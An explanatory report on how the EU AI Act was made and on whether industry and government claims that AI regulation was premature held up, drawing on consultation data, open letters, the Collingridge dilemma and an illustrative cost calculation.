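# The argument that AI regulation is premature, and how the EU AI Act's drafters answered it

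## What is the AI Act and how was it made?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is a European Union law that sets rules for selling and using AI in the EU's 27 member states. It is a regulation, the type of EU law that binds people and companies directly, without national parliaments having to pass their own laws. The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for others, such as ranking job applicants, and leaves most alone. A separate chapter covers the large models that power products like ChatGPT.

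While the EU was writing the Act, companies and some governments argued that binding rules should wait, or stay very general, because nobody yet understood what AI could do, what people would use it for or which risks would matter. This prematurity argument depends largely on how long the EU takes to make a law, what can change in the meantime and how easily the law can be amended afterwards, so this report explains the procedure first.

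### From proposal to law

The EU makes most of its laws through the ordinary legislative procedure, which involves three institutions. The Commission is the EU's executive, the Parliament is directly elected by voters, and the Council is made up of ministers from the national governments. With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose a law, according to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*. The Parliament and the Council then each examine the proposal and may amend it, and it becomes law only if both accept the same text. Each round of examination is called a "reading", and there can be up to three.

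For AI, the Commission started by asking for comments on a White Paper, which it published in February 2020. A White Paper sets out policy options before any legal text exists. The *Explanatory Memorandum* that accompanied the Commission's 2021 proposal describes the people and organisations that replied as largely supportive of regulation. In October 2020 the heads of the national governments also asked the Commission for a clear, objective definition of high-risk AI. Another reason for acting, according to the memorandum, was that some member states were already considering national rules, and companies might soon have faced different rules in different countries. The Commission therefore based its proposal mainly on the EU's power to keep its single market working. As a result, the AI Act is much like the EU's laws on the safety of toys, lifts or medical devices, with requirements that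 a product must meet before it goes on sale.

The Council worked out its position first. A working party of national experts goes through the technical points of a proposal, and the member states' ambassadors in Brussels handle the more political ones. The governments then reached a "general approach", a political agreement that shows Parliament where they stand before the formal vote. *Artificial intelligence act*, the European Parliament's running file on the law, lists their changes. Among other things, they narrowed the definition of an AI system, excluded military and national-security uses, exempted systems on the high-risk list from the requirements if they were unlikely to cause serious harm, and added provisions on AI that can serve many purposes.

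Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees shared the work. Their rapporteurs, the members who steer a text through Parliament, were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. The full Parliament adopted their text as its negotiating position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP reported. The text lengthened the list of banned uses, required some users of high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights, and largely exempted research and free, open-source components.

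That left two different amended versions of one proposal. To reconcile them, the institutions hold trilogues, which are informal meetings between negotiators from Parliament, Council and Commission. The EU treaties do not mention trilogues. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025) traces them to the early 1990s and describes how they grew from a convenience into the normal way of finishing a law. The rapporteur leads Parliament's team, and the country that holds the Council's rotating presidency speaks for the governments. They work from a document with four columns, one for each institution's position and one for the emerging compromise. Staff deal with technical points separately. Parliament's rules do not provide for publishing what the negotiators discuss, and EU judges have found that the uneven reports to its committees do not make up for the lack of transparency. Outsiders therefore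 find the last stage of an EU law, which is often the decisive one, harder to follow than the earlier stages.

A trilogue deal has no legal force until Parliament and Council each approve it. Members of Parliament can still amend it at that point, but any amendment would send the text back to the Council for renegotiation, so the deal usually stands.

The first trilogue on the AI Act took place on the evening of Parliament's vote. Others followed in July, September, October and December 2023, and the last one ran for three days. That was more meetings than usual, since laws that needed trilogues took about three each, according to Del Monte's figures for 2019 to 2024. Parliament approved the result in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council followed in May.

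The table gives the main dates, which come from the reference database European Sources Online, the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the published laws.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Commission publishes its White Paper | 19 February 2020 |
| Commission proposes the AI Act | 21 April 2021 |
| Council adopts its position | 6 December 2022 |
| Parliament adopts its position | 14 June 2023 |
| Negotiators reach a political deal | 9 December 2023 |
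| Parliament and Council sign the adopted law | 13 June 2024 |
| The Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 |
| Parliament and Council sign the first amendment | 8 July 2026 |

The Act's duties start to apply in stages after its entry into force. The 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the dates for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

The AI Act took almost 38 months from proposal to signature. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *The EU law-making process* (2024) gives an average of 13 months for laws that Parliament and Council agreed at first reading between July 2019 and the end of 2022. The comparison is a little unfair because more than a quarter of the laws in that parliamentary term needed no trilogue, and some of those only tidied up existing acts or went through an urgent procedure. The AI Act has 113 articles and covers uses as different as border control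 and exam marking. Still, a company in 2021 could reasonably, and correctly, have expected several years to pass between the first draft and the first enforceable duty.

### Providers, deployers and the purpose of a system

Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines a provider as any person, company or public body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, even for free. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes such as asking a chatbot for holiday tips. So a firm that sells software for sorting CVs is a provider, and an employer that uses it to sort applications is a deployer.

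Which duties apply depends largely on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends for it, including the context and conditions of that use. The instructions, the technical documentation and the provider's sales material all count as evidence of that purpose. For example, the Act imposes no requirements on a program that sorts short texts into two groups if its maker sells it to filter junk email, but nearly the same program is classed as high-risk if the maker sells it to pick out promising job applications.

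This gives considerable weight to what the provider chooses to write down. The drafters made evasion somewhat harder by counting advertising as well as manuals, so a firm cannot market a product for recruitment and disclaim that use in the small print. When providers of high-risk systems assess risks, they must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the drafters defined as use outside the intended purpose that may well result from ordinary human behaviour.

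### Four tiers for systems, and a chapter for models

The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers.

Prohibited practices are at the top. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine, including social scoring and the indiscriminate scraping of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. The Act also bans employers from using camera systems to read the moods of staff from their faces, except for medical or safety purposes. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, added by the 2026 amendment, covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

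Below these are high-risk systems, which firms may sell only if the systems meet detailed requirements. A system can be high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex I lists EU product laws. AI that serves as a safety component of a surgical robot, for example, is high-risk if the product law requires an outside check of the robot. Annex III lists specific uses in eight sensitive areas, and covers the CV-sorting software as well as software that marks exams or decides whether someone is creditworthy. A provider whose system appears in Annex III may still conclude that it poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk, but must document that assessment and register the system in an EU database.

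The requirements are fairly general. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, providers need a system for managing risks, sound training data, automatic logs and a way for humans to oversee the software. Before selling the product, they must show through a conformity assessment that it meets these requirements. An independent body has to carry out the assessment for some systems, but providers do it themselves for most uses in Annex III, including recruitment.

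A phrase like "sound training data" gives an engineer little guidance. The Act's drafters left much of the technical detail for engineers to settle later in harmonised standards, technical documents that the European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has listed a standard, the EU presumes that a system built to it meets the matching legal requirement. A provider may take another approach, but then has to make its own case that the system meets the requirement.

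The third tier carries only transparency duties. A customer-service chatbot must tell people they are dealing with a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake (a realistic fake image, recording or video of a person or event) must disclose that AI made it. A system can be subject to both these duties and the high-risk requirements.

The scheme imposes no duties on any other AI systems, such as spam filters and AI opponents in video games. The European Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would fall into this category. It made that estimate while preparing the 2021 proposal, before most people had used a chatbot that could write an essay, so the figure reflects the drafters' expectations more than today's market. They expected the law to affect a minority of products and leave the rest of the industry alone.

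General-purpose AI models have a separate chapter, outside the tiers. The Act defines them as models with "significant generality", meaning that they can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can build them into their products. A model becomes a system when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. ChatGPT is a system, while the GPT model underneath it is a general-purpose model. EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a note by the European Parliament's research service, summarises the law as regulating systems according to their risks and models according to their capabilities. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because of what the Act calls systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm specific to models of that strength.

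Both sets of rules can apply to a single product. Suppose a small company builds a recruitment tool on one of OpenAI's models. OpenAI is responsible for the model under the general-purpose chapter. The small company, as the provider of a high-risk system, has to meet the full set of duties for that system, although it may know little about how OpenAI trained the model.

Changing any of this normally requires repeating the procedure described above. However, Parliament and Council have let the Commission amend certain parts of the Act, including the list of uses in Annex III, by delegated act, which does not require a new law. Parliament and Council have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. An objection from either one blocks the change. They can also revoke the Commission's power to make such changes.

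### ChatGPT arrives halfway

The Commission expected AI to keep changing. It opened its Explanatory Memorandum by calling AI "a fast evolving family of technologies" and promised a "future-proof" definition, along with mechanisms for adapting the law as "new concerning situations emerge". It aimed the rules at uses where concern was already justified or could "reasonably be anticipated in the near future".

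OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nineteen months after the AI Act was proposed and a little over eighteen months before it was signed. The Council adopted its position six days later, on a text that its working parties had been preparing since long before the release. Parliament still had half a year to settle its own position, and its committees used some of that time to work on their draft. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, the press release on that draft, announces special rules for "foundation models like GPT"; "foundation models" was then the common term for general-purpose models.

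Apart from its timing, ChatGPT was awkward for the proposal because the Commission had sorted AI by intended purpose. ChatGPT can draft a wedding speech, explain a tenancy agreement or rank a stack of CVs, and its provider does not sell it for any one of these purposes. Asking for a fresh proposal would have meant restarting the legislative process, but keeping the original scheme would have produced an AI law with few rules for the product most Europeans now associated with AI. The negotiators tried to fit the new models into the text during the trilogues, and the dispute over how to do so nearly caused the whole law to fail, as IBTimes UK's *EU Provides Final Seal Of Approval For World's First Artificial Intelligence Laws* recounts.

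## What did companies say was premature?

Companies and governments that thought the EU was regulating AI too early made at least five different demands, and it is easy to mistake one for another:

- No new law yet. Data-protection, equality and product-safety laws already apply to AI, and the EU should find out what they miss before adding to them.
- Principles only. The EU should pass a short, general law and let an expert body work out the detail and keep changing it.
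- Uses, not models. The law should cover what people do with AI, such as ranking job applicants, and leave the underlying models alone.
- Self-regulation first. Companies should start with voluntary codes, and penalties should come later if the codes do not work.
- A later start. The law can stay, but its duties should not apply until companies are able to meet them.

Only people who wanted no new law yet were against having an AI Act. A company that wants the law to cover uses but not models could accept strict rules for recruitment software immediately. One that wants the law to set only principles also accepts a binding law, even for the most powerful models, as long as someone other than the legislature writes the tests. Those who want a later start accept nearly everything except the date. From 2020 to 2023 the argument was mostly about what the law should contain. The demand for a later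 start came last, when company executives asked for a two-year pause in July 2025, with the Act already in force.

### What companies told the Commission in 2020

The European Commission consulted the public on its White Paper from 19 February to 14 June 2020, according to its web page on the results, *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The consultation drew over 1,250 replies, counting both survey answers and separate position papers, according to *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020) by AENEAS, an electronics industry group.

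Science|Business, a news service that covers research policy, reported that 42% of respondents wanted a new regulatory framework for AI, another 33% thought the EU could deal with AI by changing existing laws, and 3% were content with the law as it stood. The 33% were not asking the EU to wait. Product-safety law at the time, for example, mostly left out software sold on its own, and amending it to cover such software would have meant new binding rules.

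These are not percentages of companies. Private citizens made up 35% of the respondents and small and medium-sized firms only 7%, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), the official analysis that accompanied the proposed Act. Among those smaller firms, 40% wanted new legislation, 37% saw gaps in the existing laws and 16% thought the existing laws were enough. Most large businesses also found current law insufficient. Still, companies of all sizes were about twice as common among the satisfied respondents as among respondents in general. (That would imply that roughly 6% of small firms were satisfied, not 16%, so the Commission probably calculated the two figures on different bases.)

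The most quoted figure for business is 54.6%, the share of industry respondents who agreed that any new compulsory requirements should apply only to high-risk uses. Science|Business presented this as a slim majority of companies in favour of new legislation for high-risk AI, which slightly overstates the result. A company could have agreed because it wanted rules for dangerous uses, or because it expected rules anyway and wanted as few as possible. The question was about the scope of the rules, so the answers are weak evidence of when companies thought they should be introduced.

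Few of these companies argued that the risks were imaginary or unknown. When the Commission asked about the concern that AI might breach fundamental rights, 87% of large businesses and 85% of smaller ones called it important or very important. Only one large business called it unimportant. At least 11% of large companies and 10% of smaller ones objected to the scope instead, saying the White Paper's definition of AI was too broad. The Commission attributed this to worry that the new requirements would cover too many products.

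The trade associations took a similar position. In its reply to the White Paper, DIGITALEUROPE (2020), which represents digital technology companies, proposed "a balanced yet effective AI regulatory framework". By November, DIGITALEUROPE (2020) was asking for changes to the law aimed at high-risk uses, along with "soft law", meaning rules without legal force such as voluntary codes, labels and guidelines.

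### The surveys in the impact assessment

In its impact assessment, the Commission used several business surveys to support its case for legislation, but these surveys are weaker evidence than they seem.

TÜV, the German technical inspection association, surveyed 500 companies. The Commission reported that 87% favoured a risk-based approach to regulation and 84% wanted AI products to carry clear labels. It added in a footnote that 54% thought regulating AI inhibits innovation. These answers are compatible, because a manager can expect regulation to slow innovation and still prefer rules that focus on dangerous uses to rules that cover everything. The 87% figure therefore does not show that companies wanted legislation soon. TÜV was also hardly neutral, since its members make money by testing and certifying products.

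The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,640 companies in 30 European countries, and 69% named a "need for new laws or regulation" as an obstacle to adopting AI. The Commission took this as a sign that unclear law was holding companies back. But the phrase could equally describe companies that hesitate to buy AI because they expect new laws and don't know what those laws will require.

A third figure came from a study by the consultancy McKinsey and the Commission's digital department, in which 42% of EU executives thought that a policy to promote AI should include "guidelines or regulations" to keep its use ethical and transparent. Executives who wanted only a voluntary code would have chosen the same answer as those who wanted a law with fines.

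The surveys show that companies disliked being unsure of their legal position. In TÜV's survey, 42% expected legal trouble from using AI. This uncertainty could be a reason to legislate quickly or to leave the law alone, depending on whether a company thought the new law would be clearer than the old ones.

### Fourteen governments ask for soft law

In October 2020, ministers from 14 member states sent the Commission a non-paper, or informal position paper. Denmark led the group, according to Justicia's *EU nations call for ‘soft law solutions’ in future Artificial Intelligence regulation* (2020), and France, Spain, Poland, the Netherlands and Sweden were among the other members. *Politico* reported on 8 October that the ministers were asking the Commission not to over-regulate AI. Six months later, the Commission cited the paper as evidence that governments supported a common European approach.

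In *Innovative and Trustworthy AI*, ministers from Denmark and 13 other EU member states wanted the EU to rely on self-regulation, voluntary labels and technical standards "as a supplement to existing legislation". Their reason was a version of the prematurity argument: "Soft law can allow us to learn from the technology". They suggested a voluntary European label that would show customers which AI products were secure and responsible. Companies would join because the label helped them sell, and governments would meanwhile find out which problems came up.

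However, the ministers also welcomed the Commission's plan for a European framework. They wrote that the EU needed "a risk-based legislative framework" to address risks to people or society that existing laws did not deal with. They wanted high-risk AI to be "the exception rather than the rule". The Danish Government, which organised the non-paper, had taken the same position in its own reply to the White Paper, calling a new risk-based framework appropriate for serious risks that existing law did not handle well. So it wanted a narrow law, with voluntary measures covering the rest.

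The ministers also warned against judging risk only by sector and application. They thought this would classify too much AI as a serious risk and tie the rules to a "static picture" of where people used AI in 2020. They wanted the EU to weigh how likely and how severe a harm would be. Three years later, technology companies argued that the law should regulate AI based only on its application.

Germany, which held the Council's rotating presidency at the time, did not sign. Justicia noted that Germany's position might conflict with the softer approach. A German government commission on data ethics had already proposed five levels of regulation, from none for harmless systems to a ban for the most dangerous.

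The Commission considered a voluntary label much like the one the ministers suggested. Companies that chose to join would have had to meet requirements on data, documentation, transparency, human oversight and accuracy, and assess their own systems against them. National authorities would have monitored the systems after they went on sale, and could have suspended the label or fined companies that gave misleading information. The Commission saw some merit in this "more gradual regulatory approach", but thought a label would do too little for legal certainty or for a single European market. It was more dismissive of ethical principles without enforcement, because people harmed by a system couldn't rely on them and regulators couldn't check whether companies followed them. It eventually proposed binding requirements for high-risk systems.

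In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy revived the idea of self-regulation by proposing codes of conduct for foundation models, with no penalties at first, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models*. Of the three, only France had signed the 2020 non-paper.

### The open letter of June 2023

On 30 June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, over 150 executives published an open letter, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They were responding to the position Parliament had just adopted, which added duties for companies that make foundation models. The signatories included the heads of Siemens, Renault, Danone and Deutsche Telekom, and the three founders of Mistral AI, a young French company that was building foundation models. Cédric O, who had signed the 2020 non-paper as France's minister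 for digital affairs, also signed the letter.

The executives objected that Parliament would regulate foundation models heavily "regardless of their use cases". They expected high compliance costs and legal liability to drive innovative companies and investors out of Europe. Their letter is the clearest statement of the prematurity argument because they wrote that "we know very little about the real risks" of generative AI, or about its applications and business model, and that European law should therefore state only broad principles. They wanted an EU body of experts to apply the principles and keep adapting them as the technology changed and concrete risks appeared. It would work "in dialogue with the economy", which presumably means with companies like theirs.

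The executives' claim of ignorance applied only to generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. They did not claim that nobody understood the risks of software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, which the Commission had already put on its high-risk list, and they did not ask the EU to shorten that list.

They also wanted more regulation than the sentence suggests. In the paragraph just before it, they had named three requirements that "must be enforced": a duty of care in developing models, standard labels for AI-generated content, and safety testing before a new model is released. Developers would have to run the safety tests before anyone knew what customers would use the model for, so this requirement would apply to models regardless of use, which is what the executives had criticised Parliament for. The two positions are consistent only if their real objection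 was to how Parliament wanted to regulate models. The letter supports this reading, since in it the executives criticise a "rigid compliance logic" but accept an "undeniable need for proper regulation". They also propose a legally binding framework shared with the United States.

Much would then depend on the expert body, but the executives wrote very little about it. They did not explain whether it could fine a company, who would settle disputes over its rules, or what would apply before it had written any rules.

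They were more confident about the benefits of generative AI than about its risks. They called its applications and business model largely unknown, but predicted that it would replace search engines, become everyone's daily assistant and give the countries with the best models "a decisive competitive advantage". These predictions may all have been right, but someone who can foresee that much about how people will use a technology can probably foresee some of the harm as well.

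Two outside experts responded in Fortune. Francine Bennett, then interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that researches AI ethics, agreed that people were "still learning about the potential opportunities and risks", but saw this as a reason to protect the people affected. Georg Ringe, a law professor at the University of Hamburg, was more sympathetic to the executives, but his objection was about competition and did not depend on how well people understood AI's risks. He argued that no other jurisdiction had a comparable law and that start-ups would suffer most because the largest companies have "an armada of lawyers".

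### Uses, not models

The trade associations argued more narrowly for keeping the Act risk-based. In February 2023 a group of them issued a statement backing the Commission's "original intent for a risk-based approach to AI" (Insurance Europe, *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act*, 2023). In September, according to the technology lobby group CCIA Europe (2023), 15 associations urged the negotiators to regulate only high-risk applications of general-purpose AI and leave the underlying technology alone. The associations wrote that they shared the Act's aims and had supported risk-based regulation since the Commission's proposal (DOT Europe, *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation*, 2023). By this stage the industry was defending the Commission's 2021 draft against changes that Parliament and the governments wanted.

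BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023) sets out the argument most fully. Six associations of technology companies, including CCIA Europe and DOT Europe, issued it on 27 November 2023, less than two weeks before the final deal. It relies on technology neutrality, the principle that a law should treat the same activity the same way whatever technique is behind it. An employer's CV-sorting software can harm an applicant whether it runs on a simple statistical formula or a large language model. Under this principle, the same requirements should apply to both, and the Act should not have a chapter for one type of model.

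The associations also thought the negotiators did not know how to decide which models needed stricter rules. The drafts at the time singled out models that were "highly capable" or had "high impact", but the associations replied that neither label had a clear connection to the risk of a system built with the model. A model that does very well on tests might be used to write advertising copy, while a weaker one might help decide who gets a loan. They wrote that any technical measure should rest on the current scientific consensus and on consultation with industry, academics and civil society. Four days earlier, some thirty digital industry organisations had argued more bluntly that the concept of a high-impact model "cannot be measured and is not future-proof", as Agence Europe's *Thirty organisations insist on need to base approach to legislation* (2023) reported.

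These organisations feared that the law's categories would stop fitting the technology. In June, the executives had worried more that its requirements would be too strict for the risk. Legislators have to deal with the two problems differently, because an expert body can loosen a requirement that turns out to be too strict but can do little if the law applies to the wrong set of models.

If the law covered only uses, most of the work of complying would fall on firms like the small maker of recruitment tools mentioned earlier, which know little about the models inside their products. The six associations saw this problem and asked for the Act to include a mechanism to ensure that model developers told the companies using their models about the models' capabilities and limits. This would still place a legal duty on model developers, though a modest one.

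The associations also objected to new copyright requirements for training data because negotiators had added them late, without an impact assessment or a consultation. The EU could have done both in a few months, and this objection did not depend on AI being hard to predict. The US government warned that the Act would hurt smaller European companies and benefit only the largest ones, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s IT sector worried AI Act ‘misses mark on tech neutrality’* (2023).

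### Yann LeCun and the jet airliner

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, came closest to arguing for no regulation at all. "Regulating research and development in AI is incredibly counterproductive," LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told the Financial Times in an interview of 19 October 2023. He compared rules for the leading models to rules for jet airliners in 1925, before anyone had invented them. He also said the debate about whether AI might wipe out humanity was "very premature" until somebody had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat.

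He opposed regulation of research and leading-edge models driven by the fear that they might escape human control. Gizmodo's summary of his view, "AI is too dumb to regulate now", was broader than his argument. He was speaking two weeks before a British government summit on AI safety, when Hinton and Bengio wanted to slow down work on the most advanced models. In the interview he gave no opinion on rules for recruitment software or credit scoring, which make up much of the AI Act.

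LeCun based his argument on what he thought the models of 2023 could not do, such as plan, reason or understand how the world works. That argument would no longer apply once systems could do these things, whereas the executives' letter sets no such limit. His other argument does not depend on what models can do. He accused some leading AI companies of wanting "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety", meaning rules that would protect them from competitors. Meta was releasing its models openly for others to build on, so it stood to lose more than its rivals from any law that restricted such releases.

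LeCun had also signed the executives' letter in June, which included a demand for enforced safety testing of new models. He may have seen no contradiction, because testing models before release does not restrict research.

### Who wanted no law at all?

Almost no one publicly asked the EU not to pass an AI law. The table shows what each group said was premature and which binding rules it was willing to accept.

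| Who | Version of the claim | Binding rules they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark and 13 other EU member states, October 2020 | Self-regulation first, in part; new law only where existing law falls short | A risk-based law for serious risks that existing law misses |
| Executives' open letter, *Artificial Intelligence*, June 2023 | Principles only; uses, not models, in part | Duty of care, labelling and safety testing |
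| CCIA Europe and 14 other associations, September 2023 | Uses, not models | Rules for high-risk uses |
| LeCun in the Financial Times, October 2023 | No new law yet, for research and leading-edge models | None mentioned in the interview |
| BSA and five other associations, November 2023 | Uses, not models | Rules for high-risk uses, and information-sharing by model developers |

The respondents who came closest to opposing any new law were the 3% who were content with existing law in 2020. The share was somewhat higher among small firms. The real number of opponents may have been higher, because companies consider what they can get when they choose their public demands. By 2023, both Parliament and the Council had adopted positions in favour of an AI Act, so an association that would have preferred no law had little to gain by saying so and could do more for its members by asking for a narrower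 law.

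## Is not knowing what AI will do a reason to wait?

People take precautions against things they don't fully understand all the time, so the executives' complaint in June 2023 that little was known about generative AI does not by itself show that the EU should have held back. The prematurity argument needs several more steps. Written out in full, it goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody yet knows well what AI can do or what people will use it for.
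2. Legislators who write binding rules without that knowledge will produce obsolete rules, whose categories no longer fit the technology, or miscalibrated ones, which demand too much or too little for the risk.
3. Such rules are hard to undo.
4. Waiting brings the missing knowledge at a tolerable cost.
5. So binding rules should wait.

The Commission accepted much of the first two statements. Most of the disagreement is about how hard it is to undo a bad rule and how much harm waiting would do.

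### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, gave the best-known account of this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. People can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them while they can still change the technology, and this is seldom the case. Early on, they could change it easily but can't tell what harm it will do. Later they can see the harm, but by then "control has become costly and slow". In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Today everybody knows about the pollution, but so much else depends on the car that changing it means changing many other things.

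LeCun's remark about regulating jet airliners in 1925 relies on the first half of the dilemma, while anyone who wants early rules can rely on the second half.

Writers on law and technology often discuss the Collingridge dilemma together with the "pacing problem", the tendency of law to change more slowly than technology, as the free-market policy blog Technology Liberation Front does in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). *What is the Collingridge dilemma*, by the Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki, gives the example of blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, which spread for about a decade before governments began to make decisions about it. The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that knowledge of a technology's effects comes late because they become visible only once people have built it into products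 and used it on a large scale.

Slow lawmaking also gives both sides an argument. It makes an early draft more likely to be out of date by the time it becomes law, as happened when ChatGPT appeared halfway through the AI Act's passage. But it makes any wait longer. If the Commission had held back its proposal until ChatGPT's release, and the procedure had taken as long as it did for the AI Act, Parliament and the Council would have signed the law in January 2026. That estimate doesn't include the 14 months between the White Paper and the proposal.

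Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct, rather than early or late control as such. He reasoned that early in a technology's life, people don't know all the possible outcomes, let alone how likely each one is. A decision is easy to correct, in his sense, if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can soon repair it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, add that he favoured options with low fixed costs when nobody knows what a correction would cost, because less money is lost if the decision is wrong. They also find that researchers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with this advice.

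Collingridge's case studies covered technologies such as nuclear power stations and high-rise housing, but his test can also be applied to laws. By that standard, a law is better if its errors show up early and legislators can amend it quickly. The test also applies to a decision not to legislate, which is easy to correct only if somebody would notice the harm while the technology was still easy to change.

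Croy objects that the advice assumes knowledge Collingridge said people lack. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, and someone who is truly ignorant can't say how much is worth spending on it, because the mistakes might turn out to be trivial. Croy concludes that people need at least some ability to predict, and that they usually have it. The electric car was a new technology in 1990, but anyone could forecast its effects much better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the first cars.

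### How much was unknown?

The European Commission did not know a lot about where AI was heading when it proposed the Act, judging by its 2021 impact assessment. It noted that most AI systems were still rule-based, meaning that they followed instructions written by programmers. ChatGPT, which appeared the following year, runs on a model trained on vast amounts of text. The Commission also lacked a reliable figure for the size of the market. It gave two estimates of AI investment in the EU in 2020, €3.5 billion and €10.7 billion.

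People already knew a good deal about some uses, however, and in the same document the Commission listed harm that had occurred. In 2018 a Finnish tribunal had prohibited a credit company from using certain statistical methods to score applicants. A Dutch court had ruled against software that looked for welfare fraud. In the United Kingdom, speech-recognition software used to detect cheating in English exams had reportedly led to the wrongful deportation of up to 7,000 people. A new program for scoring borrowers resembles Croy's electric car, because people already know what can go wrong when a lender unfairly turns someone down, while a chatbot that will attempt almost any task is closer to the car of 1908.

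A supporter of waiting could fairly reply that these cases show the old laws working, since the Finnish tribunal needed no AI Act. But the tribunal could act only because the case had reached it. The Commission answered that people often do not know that software played a part in a decision about them, and that no law required providers to keep the records an authority would need to reconstruct the decision. The known cases may be a small part of the total, but nobody can say how small without those records.

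### Do early rules go wrong, and do they stay wrong?

The AI Act borrows its structure from product-safety law, which is critics' best reason to expect it to fit AI poorly. *The European Union AI Act*, an early 2024 analysis by the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, argues that product-safety rules work for products with a single purpose, because someone can assess the risks of that purpose. A large language model has almost unlimited purposes, so nobody can assess all their risks in advance.

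The Commission chose a broad definition of AI because one tied to a particular technique, such as machine learning, could "quickly become outdated". A broad definition is less likely to become obsolete than a narrow one, but more likely to cover simple software that may need no special rules. Legislators who know little about the future must risk one of these errors, though they can choose which.

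Waiting does not avoid miscalibrated rules either, because older laws stay in force in the meantime, and the legislators who wrote them knew even less about AI. According to the European Commission, EU laws protecting fundamental rights placed most duties on the organisation using a system and often none on the company that built it, although the builder might be better placed to prevent the problem.

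Bad rules are often hard to undo in the EU, because amending a law normally takes the same procedure as passing one. The European Commission planned to publish its first evaluation of the Act five years after the rules began to apply, according to its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021). Companies that have paid to comply may also come to like a rule that keeps out newcomers. The Commission warned that dominant technology companies might try to steer AI standards towards their own business practices.

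Still, Parliament and the Council amended the Act in 2026, before its high-risk duties had begun to apply, so an EU law can be corrected, though slowly. Correcting an unregulated technology can be slow too. Suppose an employer has dismissed its recruiters and rebuilt its hiring around a program that turns out to be biased. To comply with a new rule, the employer would have to replace the program and hire and train people to do its work. Genus and Stirling describe how competition makes this worse, because rival firms work on improving the established design and stop exploring others.

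### What does waiting teach, and who pays for it?

People learn things from experience that no committee could work out beforehand. The 14 governments that asked for soft law in 2020 wanted the EU to learn this way. Their argument seems to have some merit, since ChatGPT's users quickly found uses that the drafters had not planned for.

But it matters who learns. The company that sells a recruitment tool can measure its error rate, while a rejected applicant may not know the tool exists. Genus and Stirling recount that Collingridge used lead as a warning. In the 1930s a scientist named Kehoe was the leading authority on lead in the environment, and his findings came to determine an incorrect limit for safe exposure. More time would not have helped much while one expert's results dominated the field.

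Waiting also benefits companies that want rules delayed, while the harm falls on people such as the students who were wrongly deported. But waiting can hurt businesses too. In March 2020, as the European Commission noted, a market-research firm predicted that sales of facial recognition would grow by 14.5% a year. By June, after complaints that the technology was discriminatory, IBM had stopped selling it, and Amazon and Microsoft had suspended sales to the police. The Commission took this as a sign of what could happen to other kinds of AI without regulation. The companies did, however, change course without any new law, though only after public outrage.

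One answer is that legislators can use binding rules to produce the missing knowledge. The Commission proposed that providers report serious incidents to national authorities and enter many high-risk systems in a public database. The authorities would then count the incidents by field, such as recruitment, and use the database to work out how common they were as a share of the systems in use. Fifty complaints about recruitment software could be alarming or trivial depending on whether employers use a hundred such programs or a hundred thousand. If nobody has to report or register anything, a regulator may know little more after five years of waiting than at the start.

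However, legislators who know too little to write good safety requirements may also ask for the wrong information. Croy makes this objection to monitoring in general. In 1908 nobody could have monitored cars for air pollution, because people lacked the foresight and the instruments. Similarly, the Commission's database covered only uses that the drafters had already thought of, so the provider of a general chatbot with no listed purpose would not have had to register it.

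Reporting duties are not especially cheap, either. The Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost a supplier that already followed normal business practice at most about €10,800 per system. Documentation and informing users made up roughly three-quarters of that.

A duty to report any serious incident is more likely to catch unexpected harms than a list of known uses, because the drafters don't have to guess which kind of system will cause them. It works less well for harm that doesn't occur as a single event, such as when a program makes slightly worse decisions about every older applicant. Disclosure duties therefore weaken the case for waiting but don't remove it, and they work best if legislators can change what must be disclosed as they learn more.

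### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how these considerations combine. They are purely illustrative and do not estimate the effects of any real law.

Suppose a rule passed today has a 50% chance of fitting badly, and a bad fit would cause society a loss of 100. The expected loss from acting now is 0.5 × 100 = 50. If the legislature waits, people suffer harm worth 20 in the meantime, and the technology becomes entrenched, so regulating it later adds a loss of 20. The total loss from waiting is 40, so waiting is better.

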